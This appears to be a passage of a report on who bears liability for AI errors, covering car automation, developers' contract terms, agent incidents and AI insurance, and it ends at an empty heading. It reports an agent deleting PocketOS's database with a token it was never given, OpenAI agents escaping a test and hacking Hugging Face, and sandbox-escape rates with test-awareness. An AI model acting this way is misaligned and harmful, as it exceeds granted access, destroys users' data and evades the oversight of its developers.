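Carmakers class automated driving in levels. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. Germany's transport authority approved Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021, and the company began selling it there in 2022. Jones (2024) reported the first American sales in April 2024 in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*.

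Drive Pilot was useful mainly in traffic jams. The American version worked at up to 40 miles an hour on selected highways in California and parts of Nevada. According to EVMagz, it also needed good weather and a vehicle ahead to follow, and the driver had ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), adds that it worked only by day and on roads for which it had high-definition maps. Some limits came from the law. The NDS Association, a mapping industry group, reported that Germany at first allowed such systems only on motorways and at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

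Journalists described Mercedes's promise differently. Quick, relying on the magazine Road & Track, reports in *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system* that Mercedes is liable for any accident caused while the system is engaged, whether or not the driver is paying attention. Hope (2022), in *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System*, describes a narrower promise to accept blame if a fault in the system causes the accident.

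These versions differ when the driver is partly at fault. Suppose it starts to rain, the car prompts the driver to take over, and the driver keeps watching a film until the car hits the one in front. Mercedes might still pay under the broad version, but it would not under the narrow one unless the system had also malfunctioned.

Mercedes-Benz's explanation, last updated in May 2024, is more cautious than either. The company says liability depends on the individual case. In Germany, a driver who fails to take due care is liable together with the vehicle's keeper, and the manufacturer may be liable for damage caused by a defect. The company adds that the same applies to conventional cars. German law has allowed Level 3 driving since June 2017, provided the driver uses the system within the limits the manufacturer specifies and stays able to take over.

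On this account, Mercedes accepts roughly what the law would impose on it anyway. It had already lost the best defence available to the maker of a Level 2 system, that the driver should have been watching. The 2022 promise may have gone further, but it is publicly documented only in press reports, not in terms that a driver could enforce.

### A more capable system without the promise

Mercedes no longer puts Drive Pilot in new versions of the two models that offered it. InsideEVs reported in January 2026 that the company was pausing the system and leaving it out of the updated S-Class. In November Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company would skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4, in which the car needs no driver to take over within its operating area. 凤凰网 reported that Burzer did not expect to mass-produce such cars until after 2030.

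The reports attribute the decision to cost, weak demand and the difficulty of certifying the system state by state, rather than to claims for crashes. Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States, which was expensive for a system that switched off when the traffic cleared. Its operating limits kept the liability bearable but made the product less useful.

Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can do far more. It changes lanes, crosses junctions, responds to traffic lights and can take a passenger from one address to another through a city such as San Francisco. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California get it in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027. But it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible, whereas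 Mercedes offered to accept liability for the earlier system, which drove slowly on highways.

Medicine divides responsibility in a similar way. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the radiologist responsible if software suggests a diagnosis and the radiologist confirms it. In both fields, responsibility depends more on whether the maker expects a person to check the system's output than on how capable the system is.

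### What a language-model product would need

The table compares the two products with a general-purpose language model and with the invoice tool imagined earlier, which only copies totals into a ledger.

| | LumineticsCore | Drive Pilot | General-purpose model | Invoice tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Detecting one disease | Driving in highway jams | No | Yes |
| Known population of cases | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis | Mapped roads in good conditions | No | The customer's own invoices |
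| Failure rate measured before sale | Yes, in a published trial | Mercedes's account of liability gives none | On tests, seldom on the customer's task | Possible, using past invoices |
| Regulator's approval | FDA | German authority, California and Nevada | Not for accuracy | Probably none |
| Limit on use that the maker enforces | Rejects poor photographs | Does not start outside its limits | Mostly rules in a contract | Could reject other documents |

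A general-purpose model is furthest from meeting the condition that the population of cases be known. Digital Diagnostics could recruit 900 people who resembled its future patients, but OpenAI cannot collect a representative sample of everything its customers will ask. Limits on a general-purpose model's use are also harder to enforce. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse heart tracings is a contractual rule that works only if customers obey it, whereas Drive Pilot would not start at 70 miles an hour even if the driver wanted it to.

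The invoice tool could have every feature except a regulator's approval, and an independent test might substitute for that. But its seller would have to be strict about updates. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new preregistered study that Digital Diagnostics ran at eight clinics when it adapted its software for a cheaper handheld camera. Google's copyright indemnity, by contrast, extends to each new Gemini model on general release. If the invoice tool ran on someone else's model, its seller would need to keep using the version it had tested, or test the new one before switching.

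The hallucination indemnities that the lawyer Sergei Tokmakov describes usually require a person to review the output, whereas Digital Diagnostics and Mercedes accepted responsibility for output that nobody would review. An indemnity that requires review is cheaper to offer, because the reviewer should catch many of the errors and will share the blame for the rest.

Prescription renewals could be a harder test. A pilot project in Utah allows the company Doctronic to have AI renew prescriptions independently. The task is much narrower than giving general medical advice, and under the AMA's policy Doctronic should accept liability for mistakes. That might not satisfy doctors. In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, proposed that the AMA draft model legislation to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing.

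### Regulation and marketing

Both companies had something to gain from looking confident, so knowledge of the failure rate may not be the main reason they made these promises. Digital Diagnostics said that accepting liability helped win over doctors, and it put the promise in its sales material. Quick reports that Mercedes believed accepting liability would help it win approval from American regulators. Mercedes also faced liability for defects whether or not it made the promise.

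Regulation may be why the eye software's developer measured its failure rate so carefully. The FDA advised on the trial's design and based its authorisation partly on the results. A developer of a general-purpose model can start selling without any comparable trial of its accuracy.

But approval and a good trial are not enough to make a developer accept liability. EyeArt, a rival system for detecting the same disease, received FDA clearance in 2020 after its own pivotal trial. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* still describes acceptance of liability as exceptional in this market, when it would be expected to be common by now if trials and approval were enough. Drive Pilot is even weaker evidence that developers accept liability because they know how often their systems fail, since the public accounts of its liability include no failure rate.

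Demand explains more, because both products appealed to customers mainly by letting them stop checking. Many primary care doctors do not feel able to judge a photograph of a retina, so a clinic that remained liable for the diagnosis would be taking a risk it could not control. A driver who remained liable for the car would still have reason to watch the road. The makers therefore almost had to accept liability to sell either product. Doing so discouraged few useful precautions, since they had already told customers that those precautions were unnecessary. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, tell customers to verify what the model writes, and customers who accept that instruction have a weaker argument for making the developer pay for errors.

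## Harm done by AI agents

Customers buy agents largely so that they don't have to supervise every step, but the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Digital Diagnostics and Mercedes, by contrast, accepted liability for products that appeal for the same reason.

### The terms on actions

OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 have a section on "dots and related agentic features", which can share content and buy things for a user. The user is responsible for their actions and transactions, and must oversee them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. If an agent orders 100 office chairs instead of 10, for example, the user has to raise the error with the bank or payment provider, and the section doesn't offer a refund from OpenAI.

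The user is responsible for what an agent does "on your behalf", but it is unclear what that phrase covers. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent never to spend more than $500, and it spends $5,000. The shopkeeper could argue that the agent was not acting on their behalf when it exceeded the limit. OpenAI could reply that the shopkeeper should have put a limit on the card.

Large customers get protection for copied output that individuals lack, but OpenAI's standard terms give neither group protection for an agent's actions.

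Anthropic's consumer terms, in effect since October 2025, define "Actions" as things Claude does for the user, such as manipulating software, processing data or interacting with other systems, and make the user responsible for all of them. Anthropic warns that Actions may not work as the user intended, and tells users not to rely on them without independently confirming that they are accurate. This advice is easier to follow for text than for actions such as deleting files, because a user can check a date before printing it but may not discover that an agent has deleted the wrong folder until the folder is gone.

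The user's indemnity to Anthropic also covers Actions. If Claude damaged a neighbour's website while working for a user, and the neighbour sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the user to pay. Consumer law might prevent that in some countries. The low cap on Anthropic's liability to consumers also applies to Actions.

Google Cloud first added terms for agentic services in April 2025. By July 2026, its terms made the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for deciding whether an agent suited the job, and for authorising its access to data and systems. The customer also had to supervise agents used in live systems, to avoid any harm they might cause.

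Google's terms also state that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", the material its output indemnity covers. Suppose a marketing agency's agent downloads a photographer's pictures from a private archive and posts them on a client's website. The photographer could sue for copyright infringement, the one kind of harm that developers cover. But the agent took the pictures rather than generating them, so Google would probably not have to defend the agency. If a Google image model had generated near-identical pictures from an innocent prompt, the indemnity would normally cover the agency.

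Control over a safeguard explains the difference better than the type of harm does, because the photographer's complaint would be much the same in both cases. Google can compare generated material with known works, but it may have no way to tell whether the agency had permission to use the archive. The law is also less settled. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, calls it an open question whether American intellectual property law makes developers responsible for what autonomous agents do.

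In October 2026 Google gave customers more responsibility for AI agents. ConductAtlas, whose summaries are machine-written, reports that terms dated 12 October extended Google's acceptable-use rules to agents. For instance, customers may not use agents for high-risk activities, or to mine cryptocurrency without approval. The customer's indemnity to Google now also covers breaches involving agents. If an agent started mining without instructions and someone sued Google over it, the customer might have to pay for Google's defence. The customer could object that it had never "used" the agent for mining.

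Makers of coding tools take the same approach. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership and liability. All nine providers left responsibility for correctness and legal compliance with the user. The documents treated an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent had done by itself.

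The sample mixes consumer and business documents, and some are old, including one from 2023 for Amazon's CodeWhisperer, so the sample doesn't show what a large company could negotiate. But Treude identifies a weakness in the terms: they rely on users to check the work, which gets harder as agents do more. Treude suggests recording separately who started a task, who approved the plan, who carried out the change and who released it. A company that had approved a plan to tidy a test database could then show that it hadn't approved deleting the live one.

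### PocketOS

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds and also destroyed the backups stored with the data. The newest separate backup was about three months old.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Customers then arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting harm was mainly lost business and several days of repair work.

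PocketOS was unlikely to recover this loss under the standard terms. According to Treude, Cursor's terms require users to defend Anysphere against claims over unauthorised use, breaches of the law or content they submit. Anthropic's indemnity would not have covered a deletion, and if PocketOS was using Claude through Cursor in the ordinary way, Anthropic's customer was Anysphere, not PocketOS.

PocketOS would have needed a warranty to recover its own losses, because an indemnity would have helped only if a rental business had sued it over the missing bookings. Neither Anysphere nor Anthropic appears to have publicly reported paying anyone. PocketOS probably bore most of the cost itself, unless it had insurance that covered an agent's mistakes.

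Several parties could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and made separate backups more often. Railway could have issued tokens with narrower permissions and stored backups apart from the data. Anysphere could have made Cursor ask before any irreversible step, and Anthropic could have trained Claude not to use a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Applying George Priest's theory would require identifying which of them could have prevented the deletion most cheaply, and that is hard to say. A separate daily backup would have been cheap, but so would a confirmation step, which would also have protected every other Cursor customer.

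### Hugging Face

In the best-known case of harm by AI agents, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI admitted this on 21 July 2026. No OpenAI customer was involved. OpenAI was itself a Hugging Face customer, and it first contacted the company about the breach in that capacity, worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

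The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes two requests from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. He wanted OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study it, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences against such attacks. Delangue did not present the figure as the cost of the breach, so this was not a claim for damages. As of late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

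OpenAI later met part of Delangue's request for public records. On 26 August it published a 37-page report. It also gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. However, OpenAI gave most of the detail to these reviewers, whom it had chosen, rather than to the public, and it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini's account of the disclosures does not mention any commitment on computing power.

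Delangue said Hugging Face didn't want to sue OpenAI, even though the harm was public and OpenAI had admitted causing it. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, quotes him describing the company as "a tiny startup with like 200 people" that lacked the legal resources. He also said the two companies were having "good conversations". A developer's legal costs could therefore stay low even if its agents did a lot of damage.

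OpenAI's clause on agents would not have protected it, because Hugging Face had not accepted OpenAI's terms as the user of these agents. If anything, the reasoning behind the clause counts against OpenAI. Under that reasoning, whoever gives an agent its access and instructions is responsible for its actions and for suitable oversight, and in this case that was OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company learned of the breach about a week late.

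### Investigations and lawsuits

State governments responded before any court did. The Iowa Attorney General's Office announced on 3 August that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states also told OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama issued its own subpoena on 24 August to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws.

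California followed with a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, as part of what the California Department of Justice calls a formal investigation in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also subpoenaed the company, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and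 hacked other systems.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general blames the breach on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. It seeks no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

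The non-profit may struggle to show that it has the right to sue over a hack of another company. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. If the court rejects that argument, the case could end without a ruling on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

The complaint relies partly on AB 316, a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had tried a similar argument without success. Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

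The Next Web suggests that OpenAI would owe more if its agents had escaped by themselves, because the whole industry would then need new defences. If an engineer had set up the test environment badly, the article argues, OpenAI would owe an apology rather than a fund. In a negligence case, OpenAI would more likely owe more for the badly configured test, because it is evidence of carelessness. An escape that nobody could have foreseen might give OpenAI a defence, even under AB 316.

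Developers therefore can't assume they will avoid liability for agents. But the cases so far concern a developer's own tests, so they provide little guidance on who would pay if a customer's agent, running on the same model, broke into the same company.

### A lower failure rate and unchanged terms

Anthropic has published figures that can be used to test whether indemnity cover changes with a model's failure rate. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This behavior resembles the PocketOS incident, in which an agent used a token that nobody had given it for its task.

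The rate fell nearly thirteenfold. If the rest of the cost formula stayed the same, cover that cost $39 per customer with Mythos 5 would cost $3.10 with Mythos 5.2. A developer that based its promises mainly on failure rates might then start offering some cover, perhaps with a low cap.

Anthropic's standard terms show no sign of this. Its commercial terms of 23 November 2026, the month it reported the lower figure, still limit its indemnity to intellectual property. It had made consumers responsible for Actions in October 2025, before it released either model, so neither figure can have prompted that clause. Google changed its terms on agents that autumn, but it added to the customer's obligations.

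Anthropic may still respond, since a few weeks is a short time to rewrite a contract. But developers can move quickly when they want to. In 2023, Microsoft matched OpenAI's copyright promise within the month.

There are also good reasons not to offer cover based on this test. The rate of 3.1% is still high. If it applied to a customer's work, an agent given 50 independent tasks would have about a 79% chance of going outside its limits at least once. The 3.1% rate is also roughly 300 times the rate at which Aerni and colleagues found long copied passages in ordinary use, although this test used a weakened sandbox, which is far from ordinary use.

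The test also doesn't measure cost. Reading one extra configuration file counts as a crossing, the same as deleting a company's records. A developer could halve the number of crossings and still owe more if the remaining ones did greater damage. To set a price, the developer would need to know how often crossings happen in customers' systems and how much they cost, and a sandbox test can't measure either.

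Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse in a customer's network, in which case 3.1% would be too low. But the weakened sandbox might have made crossings easier than they would be elsewhere, which would make the figure too high. One can reasonably believe that Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 in this respect without trusting either figure enough to base an uncapped promise on it.

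METR raised a broader doubt in October 2026. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

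METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review predates the result for Mythos 5.2 and concerns catastrophes. The risk of deleted files is much easier to estimate, so a developer could have useful data on it and still be unsure about catastrophes. But METR's doubts make the lack of cover for agents easier to understand. Grossman's reasoning about silent sellers assumes that they know their product's quality. Anthropic knows how its models behaved in certain tests but may not know how they behave elsewhere.

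The fall from 39% to 3.1% also shows that a developer can make an agent safer without promising to pay for its mistakes. Forlini reports that OpenAI improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests after the Hugging Face breach. An indemnity to customers would have given it no further reason to do so, because no customer was involved. Bad publicity and the threat of regulation probably mattered more.

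### Who should pay

The people harmed by an agent may have very different relationships with the company that developed its model.

| Harmed party | Contract with the model's developer | Did it give the agent access? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably none, since it used Claude through Cursor | Yes to its code, but not to the token for this task |
| A rental business that used PocketOS | None | No |
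| Hugging Face | Only as a supplier to OpenAI | No |

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed American law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

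Under such a law, Hugging Face would have a clearer claim against OpenAI, and a rental business might be able to sue Anthropic directly. How much the law would help them depends on whether they would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. A court might not treat PocketOS as a third party because, although it was not a party to Anthropic's contract with Anysphere, it had chosen to use the agent.

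Developers could also try to pass the cost to their customers. If a rental business won damages from a developer whose contract required the customer to indemnify the developer, the customer might pay in the end. The rental business would still be better off, because it could collect from a large company. But the developer would have less reason to make its agents safer unless the law also restricted such clauses.

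Enacting the draft could also test whether developers cover the harms they would be liable for anyway. If they still refused to cover agents, liability would look like a weaker explanation for the copyright promises too.

There is a reasonable case for leaving responsibility with the user who grants access. The user, not the developer, decides whether an agent can read a test folder or delete a payroll database, and knows what the data is worth. A developer that promised to pay for every loss would have to charge users who expose only a test folder for the risks taken by users who expose their payroll. Users who were fully covered would also have less reason to keep backups or limit an agent's permissions.

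This reasoning is much weaker for people who never granted an agent any permissions. Hugging Face could not have limited the permissions of agents it didn't know about. The reasoning also doesn't fully apply to users, because they have little influence over whether a model respects the limits they set. The rate in Anthropic's test fell because of changes to the model, which a customer can't make.

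A developer could agree to bear losses an agent caused using access it was not given for the task, leaving the customer to bear losses caused using access it was given. Both sides could often check the agent's logs to see which access it used. In a hypothetical example, an agent goes outside its permissions in 1 task in 10,000, 1 in 100 of these cases leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. Covering these claims would cost the developer 5 cents a task. At thirteen times that failure rate it would cost 65 cents, so the developer would save money by making the agent more reliable.

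The PocketOS case shows how hard that division could be to apply. The company had not given the agent the token for its task, but had left the token in a file the agent could read. Anysphere or Anthropic could argue that this amounted to access, and PocketOS could reply that an employee who finds a colleague's key in a drawer isn't entitled to use it.

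## Insurers that cover what developers exclude

Businesses can now buy insurance against false answers from AI models and mistakes by AI agents. Insurers' decisions are a second measure of confidence in the models, alongside the developers' contracts. An insurer has no model to sell and loses money if it sets its price too low, but its claims about the risk and its own ability to control that risk are partly advertising for its policies.

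### Paying when performance falls

In April 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a liability policy for AI errors through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Armilla assesses the AI systems and sells the policies, while insurers such as Chaucer pay the claims. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reposted by Armilla, explains that the policy covers a mistake only if the insurer judges that the AI performed worse than the parties initially expected.

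Suppose a hotel chain wants cover for a chatbot that answers guests' questions. Armilla first tests the chatbot and estimates how likely it is to get worse. The two sides then agree on a level of performance, such as 95% of answers being correct. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* calls this kind of measure a "Model Metric". If the share of correct answers falls to 85% and guests successfully sue over wrong ones, the insurers pay the damages and legal costs, above a deductible and up to a limit.

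If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, it gives 5,000 wrong answers at the agreed 95% accuracy, and the hotel chain bears any resulting claims. If accuracy falls to 85%, it gives 15,000, and the policy could pay. The insurers' risk therefore depends mainly on whether the failure rate rises, rather than on how high it already is. Chaucer said it would refuse systems it judged too prone to breakdown, but the article gives no threshold.

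Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss over the discount the airline's chatbot invented, provided the chatbot had performed worse than expected. If the chatbot had been giving that answer since the day Armilla tested it, the airline would probably have had to pay for the loss itself. A clinic with only a performance warranty on its eye-screening software would have the same gap in coverage for errors the software was already making when it was tested.

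Someone also has to measure the decline. If the hotel chain checks 200 answers, it should find about 10 wrong at 95% accuracy and 30 at 85%, an obvious difference. At 94% it should find about 12, and the two extra errors could easily be chance. Small declines could therefore go unnoticed or lead to disputes unless the chain checks thousands of answers.

Armilla may now cover more than a decline in performance. Even at launch, Armilla (2025) said the trigger included "critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies leading to damages". Its current sales page lists financial loss from hallucinations, mistakes by agents, and claims for defamation. The page's example of a procurement agent that orders from the wrong suppliers depends on an agreed level of accuracy, but its example of a shop's chatbot that quotes a false refund policy mentions no such level. Armilla warns that coverage depends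 on the wording of each policy.

The defamation cover fills a gap in the developers' contracts. If the publisher in the earlier example owed the businesswoman $4 million, the judgment would fit within Armilla's limit of $5 million per model. But Armilla would first have to accept the publisher, and publishing is not among the sectors it lists. It also doesn't list health care, where a wrong answer can cause much larger losses.

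The same company can buy up to $25 million of cover in total, a limit that Armilla (2026) announced in January. Ordinary policies for technology companies may offer far less. A broker at Lockton said a general policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related claims, though Lockton also sells Armilla's policies.

A liability policy would not help the publisher that printed Easter in the wrong week, because nobody sued it. Armilla has a separate product for first-party losses, a performance warranty that AI sellers give their customers and that is backed by insurers. MKIII, for example, used one to guarantee the accuracy of its loan-decision model to lenders. Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners says in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025) that the warranty pays when a chatbot operates outside its defined parameters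 and causes a financial loss. Under ordinary errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty professional work, the customer would have to sue the seller first.

### Cover for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025, combines insurance with a safety standard for agents called AIUC-1. Auditors try to make a company's agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously. An insurance policy then covers harm the agent causes, at a price that reflects how safe it is. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, compares this with cheaper car insurance for drivers who have airbags, according to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

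Kvist had worked at Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's co-founders invested in AIUC. The lead investor was Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub when it launched Copilot and had found customers wary of the tool's intellectual property risks. GitHub later indemnified its business customers against those risks. AIUC hoped that companies' worries about agents would create similar demand, and Kvist predicted a $500 billion market by 2030. Goldman's article gives no prices, limits or exclusions for the policies.

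Cowbell's policy, launched on 10 November 2026, is for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. It pays for what Cowbell calls an "AI Incident". *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that these incidents include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. The policy would seem to cover an agent that uses a token nobody gave it for the task, as PocketOS's agent did.

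The policy can cover the business's own losses as well as claims against it. In one of Cowbell's examples, a bookkeeping agent uses outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without anyone reviewing them. The clients pay penalties and sue the firm. Developers refuse to cover this kind of loss both because it comes from a factual error and because an agent acted on that error. Cowbell can also cover trademark claims, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exclude from their indemnities when the customer uses the output in trade.

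| | Armilla | AIUC | Cowbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | AI performs below the agreed level, with broader wording in some descriptions | An agent causes harm | An "AI Incident", including inaccurate output and unauthorised actions |
| Whose losses | Third parties' under the liability policy; buyers' under the warranty | Customers' and AI sellers' | The business's own and third parties' |
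| What the insurer assesses | Technical review of each system | Audit against AIUC-1 | How the business monitors its AI, what the AI may do and which controls apply |
| Limit | $5 million per model, $25 million per company | Not announced at launch | Not announced at launch |

Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which means that state regulators have not approved its terms and state guarantee funds usually won't pay if the insurer fails. This is common for new kinds of insurance and lets an insurer change its prices and exclusions quickly, but a small firm would need to read the policy closely. For instance, a clause that excluded agents with access to payments would make the cover useless to many of the firms Cowbell wants to attract.

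### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Other insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

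In general liability policies, "personal and advertising injury" normally includes defamation. If a furniture maker published a chatbot's false claim that a rival used stolen timber, its policy might cover the rival's lawsuit. The policy would not cover the lawsuit if it contained the exclusion in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), which applies to any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. Since the chatbot's developer doesn't cover defamation either, the furniture maker would have to pay unless it had bought a special policy.

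The words "arising out of" could make the exclusion broad. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision. If that decision contributes to a later claim, the exclusion might apply. The definition of generative AI is also broad, covering any trained system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

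Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims over almost any use or development of AI from policies that protect directors and cover professional errors. AIG and Great American also asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, according to *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*.

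It is not clear how many customers have lost cover. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Customers with such a policy might be covered, but they might have to argue their case in court. The lawyer Alana McMullin, quoted by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly, though she thinks some will hold back because exclusions make their policies less attractive.

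These exclusions are only weak evidence that insurers think AI error is uninsurable. Lam argues that underwriters who can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. Insurers may also want to sell the same cover separately. A lawyer quoted in Covington's *Who is liable when artificial intelligence makes mistakes* (2026) calls the exclusions "an opportunity to sell more coverage", as happened when insurers excluded data breaches from general policies and began selling cyber insurance.

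Insurers also have little history on which to base a price. A study by the broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, so an insurer relying on the 2024 figure would have expected fewer than half of the 2025 lawsuits. Most of those suits were not about false answers, which would make them a poor guide to the cost of factual error even if their number were stable.

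### When one flaw affects everyone

An insurer can cover thousands of houses against fire because a fire in one city doesn't cause a fire in another, but AI systems that use the same model can all fail together. Fasken's *Insurers could pull back from AI coverage* (2025) reports that insurers worry that a single failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders, a risk that traditional insurance pricing does not handle well.

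Such losses can ruin a small company, as in the earlier example of misread decimal commas, and they raise the price of insurance. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer sells 200 companies a $5 million policy each, all for chatbots built on the same model. Each company has a 1% chance a year of a loss that uses up its policy's full limit. The insurer must keep enough money in reserve to pay every claim in at least 199 years out of 200, and its investors want a return of 8% a year on that money.

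| | Losses are independent | One shared flaw causes all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reserve needed | $30 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $2.4 million | $80 million |
| Price of each policy, before expenses | $62,000 | $450,000 |

The failure rate is the same in both columns, but the price is about seven times higher in the second. An insurer that refused to sell at $62,000 might therefore think the model was quite reliable.

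Real risks lie somewhere between the two columns. A hotel chatbot and a bookkeeping agent might use the same model, but outdated tax rates in that model would affect only the bookkeeping. An insurer can also limit how many policies it sells for any one model. But there are only a few large developers, and Weldon cites a warning from the insurer AXA XL about businesses' dependence on them.

A developer can spread the risk much less than an insurer whose customers use many different models. Every customer it covered would be using one of its own models, often the same version, so its position would be closer to the second column. This is a good reason for a developer to refuse to cover error for everyone, even if it could afford to cover any one customer.

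Armilla's original trigger could make this problem worse for the insurers behind it. A chatbot's usual mistakes are spread over the year and differ between companies, but an update to the underlying model could push many companies' systems below their agreed levels in the same week. The policy therefore excludes the predictable errors and covers those most likely to occur at many companies at once. Armilla's $5 million limit caps the payout for one company's model, but a hundred companies could still claim at the same time.

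### How much the developers could pay

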